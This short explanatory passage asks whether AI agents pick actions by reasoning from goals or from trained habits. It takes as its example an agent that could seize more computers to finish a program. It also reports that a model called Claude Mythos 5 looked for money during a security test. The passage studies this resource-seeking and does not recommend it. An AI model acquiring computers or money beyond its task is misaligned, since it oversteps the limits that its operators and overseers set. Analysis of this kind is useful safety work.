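Researchers also disagree about whether a model chooses its actions by reasoning from a goal at all. A programming agent might understand that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing a program and still simply write the program, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. People do both. Experts often rely on trained habits in familiar work, but reaching the Moon required working backward from the goal to the means.

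Current models can also do the second kind of reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it looked for money during its security test. To predict whether a model will seek such means, an observer therefore needs to know both which goals it has and when it reasons this way.
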